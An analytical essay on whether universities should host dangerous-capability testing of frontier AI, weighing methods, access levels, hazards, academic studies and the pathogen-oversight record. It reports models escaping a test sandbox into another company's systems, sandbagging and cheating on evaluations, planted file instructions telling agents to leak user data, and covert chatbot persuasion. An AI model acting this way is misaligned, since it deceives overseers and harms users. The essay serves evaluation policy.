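# Should dangerous-capability testing of AI be housed in universities?

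## What does dangerous-capability testing require of its host?

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. It usually covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the manipulation of people. Testers concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They try to finish before a company releases a model, while the company or a government can still act on the result.

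AI companies test their own models, and outside evaluators then test some of them again. These evaluators include government institutes such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also include private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and some university researchers. All of them need a host, an institution that employs the testers, runs the facility and is accountable for what happens there. What the host must be able to do depends on the tests.

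### Four ways of testing

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill, however impressive, as dangerous only if it removes or noticeably lowers an obstacle between somebody and a plausible way of doing harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment still leaves its user without centrifuges, but one that can break into a network on its own may give a would-be hacker nearly everything they lack. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which harm they are testing for, who is trying to cause it and what that person already has.

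The quickest method is a question set. Experts write questions that require specialist knowledge, and testers give them to the model and score its answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of troubleshooting problems from laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR estimates that the set cost about $0.4 million, and testers can reuse it on each new model. When models scored below experts, a poor result was some reassurance. Most biology sets no longer provide that reassurance because models now outscore the experts. A high score also doesn't show whether a beginner could put the answers to use.

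Testers can observe a model's hacking ability directly on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model starts from some foothold and tries to reach a target. UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that had been through a security review, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and roughly $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore measures skill against a well-built but unguarded network and does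 not predict what would happen to a company with defenders on duty.

An uplift study brings people into the measurement. It compares how well they do a task with and without the model, and so gets at how much the model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

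U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means the model gives no help, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning in itself, because the model has enabled people to do something they otherwise could not.

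One such study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on tasks done entirely on a screen. Those with AI models reached an accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% for those with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test the two groups scored 0.277 and 0.051, a U of about 5.4. On a test about human pathogens they scored 0.413 and 0.104, a U of about 4. On a set of long-form virology problems, AI models made no clear difference.

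*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance with human participants. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which handles moderately hazardous organisms. Their tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, were to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave them safety training but no technical guidance.

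Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so U was 0.79. However, for 21 of the 22 intermediate stages, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Good written answers from the models of mid-2025 evidently did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

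METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Companies launched four frontier models while it was running. METR proposes an ongoing series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether testers are still interpreting the results of cheaper tests correctly. It considers skilled staff scarcer than money, especially people who can run the operations. This is a problem for a host because a one-off grant does not produce a permanent team.

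### Why testers want the safeguards off

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that block some prompts and answers. A tester who uses the released product may therefore be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Testers need to know which, because safeguards fail. Users find prompts that get around them, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. Testers therefore ask for safeguards-off access, which means access to a version without the refusals and filters. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, and UK AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. The abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the models in public use, where the safeguards are on.

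Refusals are only one way a test can make a model look safer than it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a test that misses a dangerous capability the model has. Too little computing power can cause one. UK AISI has found that the usual caps on how much computing an AI agent may use change its measured capability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve. A model may also underperform on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. Or it may cheat, as UK AISI found models doing in all of its cyber capability evaluations, in which case the score measures something other than the skill being tested.

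When studies of people understate how much a model helps, the usual causes are small numbers and poor use of the model. Active Site had planned its trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so a more practised group might have got more out of it.

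The trial was more informative about large effects. Its 95% confidence interval for U ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with a doubling but not with the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, because they consider missing a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold worse than a false alarm. That standard seems right for weapons, but it also makes trials larger, slower and harder to house.

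### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

An outside evaluator can find only what the company's terms of access allow. Charnock and colleagues sort those terms into three levels, which they match to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities (the probability the model assigns to each possible next word), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the tester chooses). White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal computations.

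| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, including from versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; outline facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance. The tester will probably find only the obvious dangers, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the responses of the filters, and a detailed account of the company's own test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards hold up under attack |
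| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus the model's internals, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate available, with some ability to detect sandbagging and to check the company's claims |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for marked jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the outcome. They think companies could grant AL2 today. The case for AL3 is less certain because, when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model, and the evidence comes from open models.

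Even the lowest level of assurance requires access to the model with its safeguards off, so a host that will not work with unrestricted models cannot offer it. But deeper access does not have to mean that the host holds the model. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers reach it through a controlled interface. The host then has to protect the connection, its passwords and the records of what passed through it.

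### How little access testers were getting in 2026

Testing in practice has fallen short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. Under the European code, 20 business days is considered enough for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about one week. A tester can run existing tools in a week, but building a new test or repairing one that failed generally takes longer.

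Conditions for testers had not improved by July 2026, judging by Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its rate limit cut them off before they could run large evaluations. The tests had also become more expensive, since harder tasks use more computing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these problems to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

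Axios relied on a handful of evaluators, some unnamed, all of whom would benefit from better terms. But their complaint fits the one-week windows recorded in Anthropic's own documents, and they have no obvious reason to invent a shared connection.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the weeks before release are the wrong time to test, because a model with aims its makers did not intend could do harm during training or the company's internal tests. If he is right, an outside evaluator needs access to unfinished models, probably for months at a time. Few companies would give such access to an institution they did not trust with their trade secrets.

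### Four hazards that come with the work

The model under test is a hazard. Without its safeguards, it will help anyone who can access it, and Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to carry out a cyberattack. Grey-box and white-box access also let a skilled user reconstruct parts of the model's design, which competitors and foreign governments would want.

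The test materials can be dangerous even before anyone uses them to test a model. Someone who reads test questions about how to make a pathogen learns which knowledge matters. Laboratory trials need cells, DNA and equipment. In cybersecurity, the materials can themselves be weapons. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder test built on zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody has yet published or fixed. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A host that holds such flaws becomes a target for those governments.

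A good test produces new knowledge that is itself dangerous, which specialists call an information hazard. A transcript may contain the harmful instructions the tester was trying to elicit, and a report may reveal how to get past a company's filters. The FrontierCyber tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* require models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so a successful run can give the tester a working attack on a product people use.

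The remaining hazard is what the model does during the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Locks, vetting and encryption keep outsiders away from a model but do little to stop it from breaking out. Six months before the disclosure, Charnock and colleagues judged the risks of wider access manageable, but the risks they considered were leaks, misuse by evaluators and strain on company staff.

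### Seven criteria for a host

The testing methods, the terms of access and the four hazards lead to seven requirements for any institution that offers to house the work.

1. Expertise. The host needs specialists in AI and in the harm under study, and for trials with people it also needs statisticians and staff who can run an experiment for months. It has to keep them between projects.
2. Access and computing power. Companies must be willing to give the host early, deep and lengthy access to their models, and the host must be able to afford tests large enough to bring out what a model can do.
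3. Security. The host must keep the model, the test materials and the results away from thieves, spies and its own careless or malicious insiders.
4. Containment. The host must keep a model under test from affecting systems or people outside it, even when the model is a better hacker than the people who built the enclosure.
5. Legal authority. The law must allow the host to hold regulated organisms, unpublished software flaws or state secrets, where a test calls for them. A stronger form of authority is the power to make a company cooperate, which would end the reliance on goodwill that Chan describes.
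6. Independence. The host must be able to deliver an unwelcome result without losing its income or its access. The question of who pays arises even in careful work: two funders of the Active Site trial each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though neither controlled the design.
7. Freedom to publish. Other researchers can check a result only if they know how the testers got it. CSIS would have developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit, but no instructions that would enable misuse. The host needs the right to draw that line itself, and people competent to draw it.

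Some of these requirements conflict. Tight security limits what a host can publish, and while developers can choose whether to grant access, an evaluator that insists too strongly on its independence may get no models to test. The requirements also do not deserve equal weight. A host with money and patience can hire experts, buy computing power and renegotiate a restrictive contract. But if it loses control of a dangerous model or a set of unpublished flaws, it cannot undo the damage, which falls on people who never agreed to the test. A serious weakness in security or containment should therefore rule a host out of the most hazardous tests, whatever its other strengths, though not necessarily out of running a question set.

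## What testing do universities already do, and what are they good at?

Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts Singapore's national AI safety institute. In 2024 the government gave that role to the university's Digital Trust Centre, which researches how to make digital systems more trustworthy. NTU is therefore the first place to look for evidence on whether a campus can house dangerous-capability testing.

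### Singapore's institute

Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre for the five years from October 2022 to autumn 2027. The centre also spends that money on research grants, help for companies and training, so AI testing can account for only part of it.

At the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the government agency IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign governments, while the university centre at NTU does the technical work. This split seems sensible because it leaves the researchers free to test models while somebody else decides what the results mean for the country.

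Most of the tests check whether AI products behave well. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission worked together to improve their methods for testing AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which consisted of 158 tasks. The institutes translated the tasks to compare the agents' behaviour across nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't do any damage.

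An agent passed the malicious tasks by refusing them, whereas dangerous-capability testers want agents not to refuse. UK AISI led the hacking part of the exercise.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's other published work is similar. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), a joint study with its Korean counterpart, examines whether agents could do routine office and customer-service jobs without leaking data. The institute reports that, across 12 tasks, agents sometimes finished the job but mishandled the data. The research projects listed by the Digital Trust Centre cover subjects such as fairness, hallucination and harmful content. None of the published tests involves pathogens, unpublished software flaws or a model without its safeguards. Singapore's example therefore shows that a university can run a national institute, but not how a university would handle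 hazardous testing.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is inside the government, led by a federal department. It runs joint tests with other countries and pays outside researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation. The first ten grants were worth C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), a small fraction of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. The projects highlighted in CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) concern disinformation campaigns, companion chatbots and the accuracy of 11 leading models, so here too universities do the safer part of the work.

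### Two experiments on persuasion

Individual research teams have come closer to dangerous-capability testing than either national institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. This is only partly university work, since five of the eight authors belong to UK AISI, though three of those five are also at Oxford.

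In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the proposals, and the researchers paid them to prepare.

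The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters did slightly better, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

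The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted very well how persuasive the conversations were. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

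A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

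These participants had all agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a company quietly tells its chatbot to push a view on people who are using it for other things. The team, from Columbia and Yale, built its own chatbot service, invited 4.97 million registered voters in three American states and ended up with 3,160 participants.

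After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, participants in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

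Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects would mean swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw an argument about it. But those who did see one barely changed their opinions either.

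This is a useful correction, but there is still some reason to worry. The team changed only the chatbot's instructions, which were deliberately restrained, whereas a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive. The participants were also warned that they might encounter persuasive material, which makes the test a little less realistic. University of Zurich researchers gave Reddit users no such warning in a covert persuasion experiment that came to light in 2025.

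### Two tests of hacking

Security researchers distinguish finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitation. Researchers at Berkeley led the project, with colleagues from two other American universities, a Max Planck institute in Germany, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The test has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw that the software's developers had already fixed. They cover ordinary programs, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (V8) and the core of the Linux operating system. The AI agent gets the vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and it has two hours to gain unauthorized control. To prove this, it must retrieve a secret code that it cannot reach legitimately. A second AI agent then checks whether the first used the intended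 flaw.

With the usual software defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. With the defences on, they still succeeded on 45 and 21 of these. Mythos Preview also got the secret code in another 69 cases without using the intended flaw, often because it had found a more useful one nearby. So a test built entirely from old, repaired flaws can still reveal attacks that the testers did not plan for.

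*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, used a live network rather than a simulated one. AI agents and ten professionals looked for weaknesses in the computer science network of a large research university. About 8,000 machines were in scope, and people were using them during the test. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work.

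The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, assigns work to several AI sub-agents at once. Its better version found nine genuine weaknesses and finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That version cost about $59 an hour, and another that cost $18 an hour beat half of the professionals. Ten people are too few for a precise ranking, and the university's IT staff let through some suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Still, hardly any other test has taken place on a network that people depend on. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while the IT staff watched the network.

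### What the teams had access to and what they withheld

All four teams worked by sending prompts and reading answers, which is the lowest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe. Their arrangements otherwise differed a good deal.

| Test | Access to models | What the team published or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion | Commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Published its data, code and 24 sample conversations; withheld all the other transcripts |
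| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, through Amazon's cloud service | Published the chatbot's secret instructions word for word |
| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Company programmes that switch off content filters for approved security researchers; an Anthropic model then unavailable to the public | Undertook to withhold any new flaw until its developers fix it or 90 days pass |
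| Lin and colleagues, live network | Commercial models, with prompts that avoided the refusals other agents ran into | Waited until the university had fixed the flaws, then published ARTEMIS for anyone to use |

The ExploitGym results depended on special access. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The access programmes remove these filters but don't undo the model's training to refuse some requests, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times. So academics can get something close to safeguards-off access if a company agrees.

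The strictest decision about publication came from the government partner, UK AISI, which does not allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the conversations often contain personal data, and that anyone with the transcripts and a record of how much each conversation changed a person's mind could use them to train a more persuasive model.

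Lin and colleagues were more relaxed about releasing a working hacking tool. They argue that defenders need cheap tools too, that attackers can easily build or find something similar, that regulators need evidence and that other scientists must be able to repeat the work. They acknowledge that some researchers disagree, including a group at the University of Illinois that kept its own hacking agents private. In their ethics statement, they report that an ethics board approved the study but mention no separate review of the decision to release the tool.

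Their claim that one more tool adds little risk was reasonable in 2025. It becomes less convincing as models improve, because anyone can connect the same free software to a more capable model. A team that releases such a tool has to judge the risk of using it with models that don't exist yet, and it can't take the tool back if that judgment is wrong.

### The case for universities

The most obvious argument for universities is their range of expertise, which covers almost everything. A large one employs virologists, computer security researchers, statisticians and lawyers, who can meet without signing a contract first. The live network test shows the benefit, since it needed AI researchers, security specialists and an IT department willing to let them attack its machines. Few companies seem likely to offer their own networks for this.

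But most of the other tests drew their experts from several places. Researchers at seven institutions wrote ExploitGym, and the work on expert persuaders involved three universities and a government institute. Experts evidently don't need to share an employer to work together. The argument for having them in one place is probably strongest in biology, where a trial needs laboratories, safety staff and plenty of willing beginners. None of these four tests was about biology, though, and Active Site, which is not a university, ran the largest public laboratory trial.

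Tenure is supposed to protect people who publish unwelcome findings, but it does not cover everyone who does this work. The covert persuasion experiment has three authors: Joshua Kalla, a professor; Yamil Velez, an assistant professor; and Julian Nikolovski, a doctoral student. In the American system, normally only the first of these has tenure. Tenure also protects a professor's job but not their access to a company's models. A company that dislikes the results can reject the professor's next application for access, and the professor could not then repeat a test like ExploitGym on that company's models with the filters off.

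Universities have a better claim to openness. Velez and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they collected outcome data, and their paper lists six departures from it. Some are embarrassing. The researchers added features to the chatbot partway through because too few people were seeing the arguments, and they ran one planned check only after looking at preliminary results. Because they disclosed these departures, readers can judge how much they matter. In the international exercise, by contrast, Seah and colleagues call the models A, B, C and D, so outsiders can't check the results against the same models.

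Openness also lets researchers build on each other's work. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,507 real flaws that a Berkeley team assembled, and ExploitGym later took many of its tasks from that collection.

University testing also helps with replication. The covert persuasion experiment included an ordinary persuasive conversation, which confirmed that AI can be very persuasive in that setting, and then showed that the setting is rare. In hacking, *ExploitBench* (2026) offers a rough check on ExploitGym. The research group Epoch AI credits it to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 flaws in V8, with all the normal defences on. Mythos Preview gained full control in 18 cases, while the models then available to the public usually got stuck much earlier. In ExploitGym, with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of the V8 tasks, GPT-5.5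 on three and the other models on none. The two tests use different flaws and set-ups, so their success rates aren't comparable, but Mythos Preview was far ahead in both. Both teams needed Anthropic's cooperation to find this out.

Training people may be the most valuable thing universities contribute, and nobody else does it on the same scale. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and most such staff learn their trade at universities. IMDA expects the centre at NTU to develop 100 research specialists, and each of Canada's first grants supports up to two postdoctoral researchers. In the live network test, computer science students watched the agents after the university's IT department trained them for the job.

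Keeping those people is harder, because doctoral students graduate and one-year grants run out. To host testing permanently, a university would have to create long-term technical posts, which most research grants do not pay for.

### Are academics too slow, too poor and limited to public models?

Academic publishing is slow, but researchers in this field rarely wait for a journal or conference before sharing their results. The Berkeley team posted its collection of flaws online in June 2025, and the conference version did not appear until 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their experiments in May 2026 and posted a paper in June. Velez and colleagues closed their final survey on 1 October and had a paper ready by 25 November.

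The experiments themselves take much longer. Those on expert persuaders ran for seven months, and participants started signing up for the covert persuasion study more than three months before its final survey closed. This makes the results dated. The live network test, for example, used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its ranking of humans and machines is now mostly of historical interest. The slow pace has little to do with universities, since Active Site's laboratory trial was slow too.

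Automated tests can be quick. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 70 minutes on each ExploitGym task, and the largest server the team rented could run dozens of tasks at a time, so a complete run should take a couple of days at most. That fits even into the one-week window that some outside evaluators have had. If a university team cannot test a model before its release, the usual reason will be that it did not get the model in time.

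Lack of computing power is a more serious objection, but it doesn't rule out tests of this kind, because the models run on the companies' computers and the academics pay for what they use. A research grant can cover the cost. Wang and colleagues' estimate of $34.55 per task puts a full run with GPT-5.5 at about $31,000. Sixteen hours of ARTEMIS cost between $291 and $944.

Measuring the most that a model can do is harder. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task and stopped it after two hours. When they extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new attacks well after the second hour, with no clear sign of levelling off. Because of the cost, they tried this with only two models, both from Anthropic. Their main figures are therefore probably too low, and underestimating a dangerous capability is riskier than overestimating it.

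Three of the four teams used only publicly available models. This was good enough for studying persuasion, since the models argued their case when asked. But because the models were already public, the results came too late to influence their release. The exceptions, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, show that a company will sometimes let academics test a model that the public cannot use.

The highest score in ExploitGym, the most ambitious of these academic tests, came from a run that the academics did not fully control. They designed the test, but Anthropic ran some of the experiments on its own models. Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions that the other models did not, and only one AI judge, an agent running on Anthropic's own software, checked its successes. Most other models had two judges from different companies. There is no sign that this distorted the result, and the Carnegie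 Mellon test's findings are consistent with it.

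## How well have universities overseen dangerous pathogen research?

Universities have little experience with the most hazardous AI tests, so the best evidence of how they would supervise them is their record with other dangerous research. Pathogen research is the closest match because a virus can escape or be obtained by someone who would misuse it, and a published method can help someone make it. In the United States, universities have overseen most of this research themselves for 50 years.

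### How a biosafety committee works

In 1975, mostly senior scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of splicing foreign DNA into bacteria, which had recently become possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines the following year. An institution that takes NIH money for work with engineered genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews nearly all such experiments. Some institutions also have their committee review other work with infectious agents.

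Each institution chooses the members of its biosafety committee. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the local community. Stony Brook University in New York, for instance, lists ten members, of whom two are outsiders, two are non-scientists and two work in the university's safety office. Both outsiders are listed with a biological specialty. This seems to be common, since Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that community members are often scientists or biosafety experts.

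Zach Adelman, who chaired the biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that researchers submit a protocol of 50 to 100 pages for review. The chair passes it to members who know the field, or to someone at another institution if no member does. The committee then discusses the scientist's experience, the laboratory and the staff's training to decide whether the team can do the experiment without endangering its own workers or the neighbours.

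The university must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. If an accident may have exposed someone in a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4), the university must report it immediately.

The guidelines are a condition of funding and are not legally binding. NIH can demand changes or withdraw its money, but it does not audit the committees. Stricter, legally binding rules apply to "select agents", which are organisms and toxins listed as especially dangerous. To hold them, laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, meet its building standards and submit their staff to background checks.

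An IBC is therefore better set up to judge whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely than whether anyone should do it.

### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but does not pass easily between them. The altered viruses spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might let the wild virus start a pandemic. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, had funded both laboratories.

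The outcry began when news spread that the teams were about to publish, according to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols*. The teams had already made the viruses by then, so the only decision left was what to do with the papers. Critics feared that the experiments could cause the pandemic they were supposed to prevent, or that terrorists would use the published methods to make the viruses. The federal advisory board on biosecurity first asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012 it accepted revised versions, and *Nature* and *Science* published them later that year. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had agreed to pause such experiments. They ended the pause in early 2013, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks in a laboratory with enhanced level 3 precautions.

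Specialists still disagree about those benefits. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, covers gain-of-function research of concern, meaning experiments that could make a microbe more harmful to people. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought this research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. A campus committee could hardly have settled the matter in 2011 if experts are still divided more than a decade later. Most of the people who stood to gain or lose from the experiments also lived far from Madison and Rotterdam.

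Committees are also handicapped because they learn about the danger mainly from the scientist who wants to do the work. Fouchier at first told *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". After the controversy began, he and his supporters started to play down the danger, as the science communicator Peter Sandman has pointed out.

### Accidents and a quarantine plan at Wisconsin

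In November 2013, Kawaoka's laboratory had two accidents a week apart, involving different modified strains of H5N1. First, a researcher dropped a culture plate, and some of the virus splashed onto his protective suit below the knee. The suit left his ankles bare. Then another researcher pricked his finger with a needle while drawing up liquid that contained virus. The laboratory's procedures did not allow needles for that task.

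Neither accident was likely to cause an infection, because flu normally enters through the airways. The university also says that neither strain was known to spread between mammals. After the needle prick, staff gave the researcher an antiviral drug and drove him home for a week's quarantine. They alerted city and state health officials and arranged for his family to move to a hotel before he arrived. A biosafety officer told NIH that it had been "an exceptional response".

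NIH disagreed, and in questioning the university it found a more serious problem. The university planned to quarantine every exposed researcher at home, even one who had inhaled the virus. NIH's guidelines called for a dedicated facility, such as a hospital room, after such an exposure. Earlier in the year, Kawaoka had told the agency that he had access to a "designated quarantine apartment". The university later attributed this to a misunderstanding between him and its administrators.

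The dispute lasted six weeks. The university had consulted outside health experts, who worried that a quarantined researcher would put hospital staff at risk and occupy an isolation bed unnecessarily. NIH threatened to suspend or end the grant. According to a letter in The Intercept's *UW Madison Lab Accident Reports to NIH*, the agency wanted a quarantine site other than the researcher's home that was suitable for a stay of up to ten days and easy to decontaminate. The university gave in and arranged to use its own hospital. On Christmas Eve, NIH allowed the work to resume.

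Ten years later, the university's vice chancellor for research defended its conduct in *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research* (Ackerman, 2023), saying that the needle prick was a low-risk exposure and that home was the right place for that researcher. Both points are correct. But Ackerman describes NIH's other objection as a discrepancy over where to send somebody after a future high-risk exposure. That understates the problem, because the university had resumed some of the world's most controversial virus research without a plan to keep an infected scientist away from an apartment building.

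Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, thinks NIH overreacted because of the political row about gain-of-function research. NIH's records of other accidents give her view some support. The Intercept and two independent researchers obtained over 5,500 pages of accident reports from 2004 to 2021, and NIH did not threaten to withhold funding in any other case the outlet examined. It often replied with a short email of thanks. But the contrast may equally mean that NIH was too relaxed about the other accidents, and NIH found the flaw in the quarantine plan only because of an accident.

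In December 2019 the same laboratory had another incident, during an experiment on how modified H5N1 spreads between ferrets. A trainee was watching two colleagues work when the air hose on the trainee's respirator came loose for a few seconds. The university told the Select Agent Program immediately. But its biosafety officer and the official responsible for select agents decided that they did not have to report the incident to NIH's policy office, because there had been no potential exposure.

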